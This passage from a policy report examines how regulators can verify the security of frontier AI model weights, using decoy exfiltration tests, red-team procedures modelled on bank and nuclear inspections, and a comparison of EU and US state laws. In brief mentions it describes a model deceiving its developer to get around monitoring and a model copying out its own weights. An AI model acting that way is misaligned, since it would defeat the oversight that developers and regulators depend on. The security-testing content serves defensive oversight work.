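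Model A therefore needs about SL2, enough to stop professional opportunists and protect the company's investment. The developer could let vetted researchers hold copies of it. Model B justifies SL4, or as much of it as the developer can manage, with few copies, hardware limits on outgoing data and no downloads outside the company. If the developer can't reach SL4, it should consider delaying the model or running it at a single well-guarded site. In either case, the developer should also watch for distillation and hide the model's full reasoning. If rivals distilled Model B and cut its lead from six months to four, the better security would still be worth $60 million, three times its cost.

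## How an oversight body can test the controls

A developer can mistakenly believe that its security is good. Anthropic, for example, did not know for eleven months that a setting had switched off filters for its contractors. An oversight body (a public regulator or an assessor it appoints) therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer believes. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have the same problem and have used mock attacks for years to deal with it.

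### Seven kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer says that only 40 people can read the weights of its best model. The table lists the evidence an inspector could get for that claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | The company has committed itself to a figure | Nobody may have counted recently |
| Written policy | The rules require approval before anyone reads the weights | Staff may ignore the rules, or the rules may allow exceptions "as appropriate" |
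| Configuration records and logs | Which accounts had permission and which ones used it | Several people may share an account, and a forgotten copy has its own permissions |
| Staff interviews | How people really work, including shortcuts that leave no record | Managers may choose who talks, and staff may fear for their jobs |
| Live demonstration | The system turns away someone who is not on the list | The company may have prepared that one system for the visit |
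| Independent red-team test | Whether skilled outsiders could reach the weights in the time they had | Testers have less time and more rules than criminals |
| Hardware attestation | The machine that holds the weights is running approved software | Approved software can have flaws, and other machines may hold copies |

The order is only approximate. Attestation comes last because a chip's signature is hard to forge, but it confirms only a narrow fact about one machine. A red-team test can cover people, software and buildings together. Interviews are easy to stage, but an engineer who mentions a copy of the weights made for debugging can save an inspector weeks of reading logs.

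Even long written policies are weak evidence that controls work. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got 0% for the role they gave internal auditors. The researchers thought the frameworks might be more useful to the companies for planning than to outsiders for holding the companies to account.

An inspector can also rely too much on the developer's own checks. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm how a developer reached its conclusions from those that apply independent methods. The first kind is cheaper, but it will probably miss any copy of the weights that the developer has forgotten.

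In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice in AI. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more unpublished information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a determined developer could probably hide something important from its auditors.

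### Choosing the attacker and tracing the routes

An inspection should start by specifying which type of attacker the developer has to resist. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any successful test attack as unrealistic, and the inspector can fail any system by imagining a stronger attacker. RAND warned in 2024 that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have consequences far beyond its own company. The oversight body should therefore choose the type of attacker, based on the harm a leak could do. In this example, it chooses RAND's OC3 class, which includes crime syndicates.

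The inspector then asks for the inventory of copies and checks whether it is complete. Cloud providers' bills can help, because several terabytes of unexplained storage may be an old checkpoint. A copy missing from the inventory is a serious finding even if nobody has accessed it.

Next, the inspector picks one copy of the weights and traces every route to it. A neglected backup is a better choice than the main copy, which the developer has probably prepared for inspection. The inspector finds out who can read the file, who can give others permission to read it, who can change the software that reads it, who holds the encryption keys, and who can physically reach the machine that stores it.

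An oversight body that asks who can get to the weights will often count more people than the developer expects. Suppose 10 people can read a backup of the weights, 30 administrators can add themselves to that group, and 60 help-desk workers can reset an administrator's login. Unless other controls block these routes, an attacker could bribe or trick any of 100 people, although the permission list shows only 10.

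### How many access grants to check

A large developer may have thousands of access grants, each of which gives one person or program a permission. The inspector can check a random sample. For each grant in the sample, the developer has to show who approved it, what task it was for and whether the task is still going on.

If 5% of grants are unjustified, each one drawn has a 95% chance of being fine. The chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one unjustified grant is

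1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%.

Rarer problems need much larger samples:

| Share of grants that are unjustified | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The inspector should draw the sample from the system's own access records, because a list the developer prepared may leave out embarrassing cases. It also helps to agree beforehand on what counts as unjustified access, because someone can usually think of a reason afterwards why a colleague needed it.

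Even if a random sample of 59 access grants turns up no problems, a developer with 2,000 grants could still have nearly 100 that are unjustified, and a thief needs only one. Such a sample can show whether the approval process generally works, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous exception, such as the setting that exempted Anthropic's contractors. If that had been one of 1,000 settings, a random sample of 59 would have had about a 6% chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore check every exemption and every administrator's account, and sample only the ordinary grants.

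### A decoy file and a commissioned attack

To test detection, the inspector can create a file of random numbers with the size and format of real weights and store it beside them. Someone on the inspection team then uses an ordinary employee's account to open the file, copy it to a less protected machine and send it out of the company. The team records when an alarm went off, when a person acted on it and how much of the file had left by then. The team should run the test once at full speed and once slowly, because an alarm that reacts to large transfers may miss small daily ones.

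The decoy tests one path that the inspector already knows about. Finding unknown paths takes a commissioned attack. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide to its tests of banks and other financial firms, describes a procedure that would also suit an AI developer:

1. The regulator asks for the test and oversees it throughout.
2. The firm appoints a control group of a few senior people, the only staff who may know about the test. If the secret gets out, they must tell the regulator immediately.
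3. An independent company studies which attackers might target the firm and writes realistic scenarios.
4. Independent testers carry out the scenarios. They and the company that writes the scenarios both need accreditation.
5. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

Some test scenarios should begin inside the network, with a contractor's account or an employee's laptop. The Bank of England values these tests because defences may be weaker inside the network than at the perimeter. At an AI developer, testers should target a decoy, never the real weights, since a successful test would otherwise create another copy to protect.

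The final report should describe how the test went, not just whether the controls passed. The European Central Bank's *TIBER test summary report guidance* (2025), written for similar tests in the EU, calls for details of which targets the testers reached and missed, what the defenders noticed, and why the successful attacks worked. It also calls for a record of any "leg-ups", meaning help that the testers received. For example, if testers can't get past the login page, the control group may give them a password so that they can test what lies behind it. Readers need to know this because reaching the decoy with a supplied password is easier than reaching it from outside.

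### What 30 failed attacks would prove

Suppose the oversight body commissions 30 attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, according to the statistical "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n after n failures and no successes. If one attack in ten would really succeed, all 30 would still fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

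Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 failed attacks. At RAND's budget of $1 million for an OC3 operation, 30 attacks would cost $30 million and 300 would cost $300 million. A regulator is unlikely to pay for 300 attacks or to find the testers to carry them out.

Even the 10% figure assumes that the attacks are independent. Real attacks rarely are. Testers learn from the same courses and use the same tools, so if one team overlooks a flaw, the next may well overlook it too. Defenders also become more alert after the first attempt. In the worst case, 30 failed attacks with the same blind spot provide no more evidence than one, and a single failed attack rules out only success rates above 95%.

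Test attacks also aren't representative of real ones. Testers can't threaten an employee's family, and they stop on an agreed date. A real thief can wait for a week when the security team is busy with a product launch, or for a new AI model that is better at hacking. Leg-ups, by contrast, give testers help that real attackers would have to get on their own.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because it proves that an attack route exists. Oversight bodies should therefore use red-team tests to find weaknesses and be suspicious of any developer that quotes a success rate from them.

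### Repairs and retests

Each finding needs a deadline that reflects the risk. The developer can withdraw an unjustified permission the same day, but installing a hardware limit on outgoing data may take a year. Until the limit is installed, the developer could keep the weights on fewer machines or give fewer people access to read them.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a summary of recent test results, advises firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk, and to fix underlying causes as well as individual flaws. For example, if testers find a password in a shared document, deleting the document removes that flaw, but the staff who put it there will probably do it again unless they get a convenient, safe place to keep passwords.

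In the retest, the inspector repeats the attack that worked and then tries a variation, in case the developer has blocked only the exact path in the report. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change. An audit of weight security might lapse, for example, when the developer moves a model to a new cloud host.

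### How regulators test banks

The Bank of England and two other UK regulators have run the CBEST cyber tests since 2014. In 13 assessments in the 2025 cycle, testers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password, not a complete break-in. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, help desks did not check who was calling, and permissions were too broad. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their systems, which would worry an AI developer most. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that the tested firms are among the most closely regulated institutions in the world.

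The same firms scored themselves above their targets in every area of threat intelligence, which means gathering and using information about attackers. The scores did not cover their defences as a whole, so they don't directly contradict the test results, but they are still a good reason not to let developers assess their own security.

The EU has made such tests compulsory for the financial institutions that its authorities select. The law, DORA, has applied since January 2025. It requires a test at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. By June 2026, authorities had told around 80 banking groups they would have to take part, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). A Danish programme had already run voluntary tests since 2019, and Eurofi quotes an official who thought attacks on live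 systems gave insights that traditional testing could not.

It is harder to show that tests make banks safer. The best evidence comes from a different exercise, an ECB cyber stress test. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) describes a study that found that banks under intense oversight, including on-site inspections, invested more in security afterwards. Banks under lighter scrutiny showed no significant change. The ECB had not threatened extra capital requirements or published individual results, so scrutiny alone seems to have had an effect. But supervisors may look hardest at the banks that most need to spend, and spending is only a rough measure of security.

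### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have to defend themselves against a "design-basis threat", a description of the attackers, equipment and tactics their security must be able to handle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests this every three years in "force-on-force" exercises, which it describes in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Inspectors first walk around the site and use a model of it to talk through possible attacks. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from serving members of US special forces. A mock attack force carries these out with simulated weapons while a second set of guards continues to protect the plant.

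Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that by 1998 the mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. In 2025 the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees that security has improved a lot, though he puts the failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year.

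The NRC's grading looks lenient in one respect. It classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance, even though each time the plant had failed to carry out its own defence plan effectively.

Independent testing has also been hard to keep. According to Lyman, the NRC shut down its first programme in 1998 under pressure from an embarrassed industry and restored it after staff leaked their concerns to the press. In 2005 Congress required NRC-run exercises by law. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028. After that, inspectors will watch a single exercise that the plant runs itself.

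The NRC says this will cut unnecessary burden and help plants find their own weaknesses. Lyman thinks it gives plants too many chances to make the exercise easier for themselves. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the early tests, called a similar industry proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman is campaigning against the change, but the conflict of interest is real, because a plant that writes its own attack scenario has an incentive to choose one it can survive.

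### What AI regulators can borrow

The most useful lesson from both fields is that the regulator should define the attacker and keep control of the test scenarios. Bank tests are also kept secret from the security team, which suits AI developers better than the announced exercises at nuclear plants. A reactor's guards will notice an armed assault even if they don't expect one, but model weights can be stolen silently, so a test the security team knows about is a poor measure of whether it would detect a real theft.

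Testing every three years would be too infrequent. A developer tested in late 2023 has since replaced the models it was protecting, and probably much of the system around them. A yearly test seems more reasonable, with extra ones after a serious incident or before a much more dangerous model. Because only a handful of frontier developers exist, this would need far fewer inspections than the 162 the NRC carried out in 2025.

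Test results are harder to publish anonymously when there are so few AI developers. The Bank of England can pool results from 13 firms without exposing any of them. If a regulator reported that one of four AI developers had failed to notice a decoy leaving its network, journalists and attackers would soon try to work out which one.

### Who has looked inside AI developers

Outsiders have had growing access to leading developers, but mostly to study questions other than the security of model weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerned the risk that the companies' own AI agents might act against them. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's voluntary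 work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute unpublished safeguard prototypes and models without guardrails for tests against biological misuse. This gave the institute deep access to the models' behaviour, but not to the systems that guard the weights.

The widest access so far began in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would work inside the company much as employees do. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a similar plan by then. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether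 it thinks a removal was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

METR had much narrower access for a review it took on before this announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. The company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

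There still seems to be no public report of an independent attempt to steal a frontier developer's weights. Private firms sell security tests to frontier developers, but a developer can keep an embarrassing result to itself. One such firm, Irregular, employs several researchers who wrote *AI Security Priorities*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which scores companies from outside, found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

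### Finding inspectors and paying them

Few people understand both frontier AI systems and the methods of intelligence agencies, and developers can usually pay them more than a regulator can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia, so that no firm needs every skill, and that the field set up an accreditation scheme. A regulator could also borrow government hackers for a few weeks, as the NRC borrows soldiers.

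Clear instructions would help less experienced teams. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-team tests second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The researchers disclose that their recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendation is probably still right, but the disclosure shows that the field is small and that many of the people qualified to design audits also sell them.

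An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be gentle. CBEST has this weakness, since firms hire their own testers from the accredited list. To limit the problem, the Bank of England urges firms to change testers between assessments and questions those that don't. Brundage and colleagues propose more safeguards:

- auditors disclose their financial ties
- standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor
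- people wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer
- a public-interest body audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

IT之家 reports that METR takes no fee from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, and that its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation. METR also relies on Anthropic to grant access voluntarily, and a company could withdraw that access after a harsh report. Assessors would be more independent if developers paid a levy to the regulator and the regulator chose the assessor.

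### Inspectors as targets

An assessor who works with several developers collects notes on the weak points of each, and those notes would be valuable to a thief. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models and ran up a large bill. Two months later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

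The simplest protection is to limit the sensitive material inspectors hold. They can work on the developer's premises and computers and take away only their conclusions. They should not receive a copy of the weights, because they don't need one to test access controls. The developer should also include inspectors' accounts on its list of insiders and apply the same limits and monitoring as it does to everyone else's, but it must not use that monitoring to find out where they plan to look next.

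### Secrecy and outdated rules

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed report on a developer's weaknesses would help attackers. But secrecy can leave the public with conclusions it cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

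The NRC publishes totals and gives Congress the details in a separate, non-public document. An AI regulator could do the same. The public version might state the class of attacker, the date and scope of the test, and whether the developer made its repairs on time. Officials would see the rest, subject to the legal powers described in the next section.

Detailed rules can also become outdated. If a regulation lists approved measures, developers have to keep paying for them even after attackers have found a way around them, and have little reason to try anything better. A rule stays useful longer if it requires a result, such as an OC3 team failing to copy the decoy. But developers then can't be sure in advance whether they comply, and the outcome depends heavily on how good the testers are.

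European bank regulation separates the legal duty to run tests from the guidance on how to run them. The ECB's guide for banks (2025) explains that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) describes how to run the tests, and officials can revise it without waiting for a new law. An AI law could likewise make the tests compulsory and leave the methods to guidance that experts update every year.

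## What the law requires and what officials may inspect

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws in force in December 2026 that deal directly with the security of model weights. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three state laws require developers to describe how they protect their weights, but a developer usually has to tell the state about a leak only if it leads to death or injury.

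| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Models covered, by operations used in training | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Security duty | "Adequate" protection | Publish security practices and follow them | Same, "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a leak | 5 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, if someone is hurt | 72 hours, if someone is hurt | 72 hours, if someone is hurt |
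| Power to inspect | Documents, the model and its source code | None in the Act | None in the Act | None known, but yearly private audits from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. In the three states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their security practices, but anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report incidents.

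### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developer to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights with access controls, but it sets no standard for "adequate".

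Most leading developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to fill that gap. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer first sets a security goal that states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. The developer then applies a list of measures, including a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, vetting of staff and outside security reviews. It may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

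The duty to report is less clear. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Theft of the weights may cause none of these. The code goes further by giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it lists exfiltration of the weights, including by the model itself, as an example. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. It is uncertain whether the Commission could fine a company that had not signed the code for failing to report a leak that had not yet caused such harm.

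Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code. It can order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model, and it can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. However, the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not explicitly let officials search premises. An inspector who wanted to trace every route to a forgotten backup, as the previous section recommends, would depend heavily on documents and the developer's cooperation.

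### Does California require a report only after injury?

For an ordinary leak or theft, yes. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and defines four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
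2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The natural reading of the first item is that all three acts are reportable only if they result in an injury. A lawyer might argue that the injury condition applies only to exfiltration, but then, if no one was injured, a developer would have to report someone who opened the file but not someone who stole it, which makes little sense.

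The second and fourth items leave narrow exceptions. Catastrophic risks include some that could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If poor storage let a model leak and the leaked copy caused damage on that scale, the developer would probably have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The developer might also have to report a model that tricked it in order to copy out its own weights, even before any harm occurred, but would not have to report a human thief who took the weights the same way.

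A separate 24-hour reporting deadline applies when an event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that learned a terrorist group had its weights would still have no clear duty under SB 53 to report this until someone was hurt.

The law's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that also counts damage to or loss of property. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not require the company to report anything. The chapter may still help officials learn about weak security, because it protects a risk employee who tells the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public.

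### What California can enforce

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The developer must follow the framework, so a company that promises to require two-person approval for access but doesn't can be fined even if nothing leaks. The developer also can't make materially false statements about its compliance. These duties cover some security failures that the reporting rule doesn't.

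"Unreleased" is undefined. It probably means weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of a chatbot it sells access to. A developer could argue that it means only models not yet on the market, but that reading would leave the weights of most commercial models unprotected. It is also unclear whether weights count as released once a developer has sent them to a few hundred approved researchers, as Meta did.

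Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies to large developers alone. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. The Act gives officials no power to enter a data centre, run a test attack or demand the list of people who can read the weights. The Attorney General can investigate under other state laws, but needs some reason to start. Developers may redact parts of their published frameworks for security reasons, but they must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a case reaches court.

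The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that summary lists no weight leaks, it would be weak evidence that none happened.

### New York dropped a broader rule

New York's RAISE Act, as originally signed in December 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report the theft or inadvertent release of model weights, unauthorised access to them, or unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The original text, on the New York State Senate's website, required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to have been hurt.

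That version never took effect. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the whole text, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition, including the injury condition. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the report until it has finished investigating.

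The amended law differs from California's in some useful ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles security, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" security. Large developers must register with the state and share the cost of oversight. The new oversight office can also consider extra reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. It might use this power to require reports of leaks that haven't hurt anyone, although a developer could object that the legislature had just removed such a rule.

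New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still recruiting for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law gives neither body an explicit right to inspect a developer's systems.

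### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has the same injury condition for leaks. The condition also appears in the text its first chamber passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. Developers must report within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, which include security practices for unreleased weights. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer sends a redacted report to the state and publishes it.

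This is the first state law to require such audits, but the audit is only as demanding as the developer's framework. If the developer promises strict limits on who can read the weights, the auditor can compare that promise with the actual permissions, but a promise of "appropriate" security leaves little to check. The law firm's summary mentions no requirement for the auditor to attempt a theft.

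### Federal rules and proposals

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of some advanced closed models to most countries. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule would have affected companies that moved their own weights abroad more than thieves, because thieves would not apply for licences.

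The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already investigate AI developers under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a developer told customers that only a few people could read its weights when hundreds could, an FTC investigation might reveal that. But this power doesn't require developers to report leaks, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

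OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have a nonbinding accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord's value for weight security depends on what the auditors' contracts cover, because an auditor hired to monitor model safety might never look at how the company stores its weights.

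Three proposals are before Congress, and none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
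| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act of July aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The SAFE AI Act would bring officials closest to the weights. However, an evaluator stationed at a company with permission to test a model would not necessarily be allowed to inspect the servers that store it. Congress would need to grant that access explicitly. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

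Neither the United Kingdom nor China appears to have a binding rule specifically about the security of model weights. The UK's 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is voluntary, as are the arrangements that give its AI Security Institute access to models. China has general rules for reporting serious network incidents, some within hours, which might cover a theft of weights, although many leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

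### Two events under each regime

None of these laws would have covered the original LLaMA, because the model was too small. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 1/18 of the EU's threshold and less than 1/180 of the American states' threshold. A more useful test is to suppose that a current frontier model leaked in the same way, through an approved researcher, and that nobody had yet been hurt. The second event is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, in which nobody is known to have obtained the weights.

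| Regime | Frontier model leaks as LLaMA did | Outsiders use Mythos Preview through a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer that signed the code | Probably reportable to the AI Office within 5 days | Possibly reportable to the AI Office within 5 days |
| EU, developer that did not sign | Unclear until serious harm follows | Unclear until serious harm follows |
| California | Not reportable | Not reportable |
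| New York, from January 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York's original text | Reportable within 72 hours if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm | Same |
| US export rule of 2025, now abandoned | No general duty to report leaks | No general duty to report leaks |
| FTC | No duty to report | No duty to report |

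The EU entries are uncertain because the code's example is exfiltration. A researcher who shares a file that Meta sent voluntarily has not broken into anything. A developer could therefore deny that this was a cybersecurity breach, but the argument would be weak because the Act's preamble specifically mentions accidental leaks and unauthorised releases. The vendor case is harder to decide. The outsiders reportedly avoided hacking tasks and took no weights, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the breach was not serious enough. Both entries also assume that the Act applies to the model, which a developer might dispute if the release was very limited.

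In the three states, the vendor case does not qualify as the first kind of incident. Nobody was reported hurt, and the outsiders used the model through its interface, which is not the same as accessing its weights. Even if they had used the model to injure someone, a developer might still argue that the incident didn't qualify because they hadn't accessed the weights.

The LLaMA leak shows how the deadlines would work for a larger model. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies on 6 March 2023, so it knew about the leak by then. Counting from that day, a 72-hour report would have been due on 9 March and a five-day report on 11 March. California's 15-day deadline would have applied only if someone had already been hurt, and would have fallen on 21 March, the day after Meta's complaint to GitHub.

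The three state laws put the duty to report on the company that trained the model, so a host such as Fireworks AI would not have to report a theft from its own systems unless it also trained frontier models. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the host takes a month to tell the developer, the state may not learn of the theft until six weeks after the break-in. A developer can reduce this delay by requiring prompt notice in its contract with the host.

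### Naming measures, naming outcomes or letting developers choose

The EU's code sets a goal of stopping certain attackers and lists measures for developers to take. The goal gives developers a reason to look beyond the list, and officials can check the listed measures before an attack happens. Developers can substitute other measures for the listed ones, which lets them use better methods but could also help them justify cheaper, worse ones.

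A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 says the bill requires developers to explain what they do but "does not prescribe any particular standards." Supporters can argue that developers know more about security than legislators do, and that public frameworks let outsiders compare companies. A company can also update its framework without waiting for a new law.

But because a state can fine a developer for breaking its own promises, the developer has an incentive to reduce its legal risk by promising less. A company that states how many people have access can be caught exceeding that number, but it probably couldn't be caught breaking a promise to use reasonable controls. New York's demand for detail should help a little. A minimum standard, such as RAND's SL3 for models above a certain level of danger, would help more, because a company could not avoid it by writing a vaguer document.

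### Self-reporting or inspection

Self-reporting takes few resources, and the developer usually learns about a leak before any official could. It is also reasonable to exempt minor cases of unauthorised use, because misused accounts and stolen access keys are common and reports about them could overwhelm a small office.

A better rule than the injury condition on leaked weights would require a confidential report whenever a developer reasonably believes that someone has copied a substantial part of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. There are only a few frontier developers, and confirmed theft of a complete model should be rare, so officials should receive few reports. An early report would let officials warn other developers who might face the same attackers, and give hospitals or power companies time to prepare for misuse. A report made after someone has died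 comes too late for either. Fear of publicity is not a good reason to wait, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

Even under a good reporting rule, developers can't report a theft they haven't noticed, which is the main argument for inspection. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

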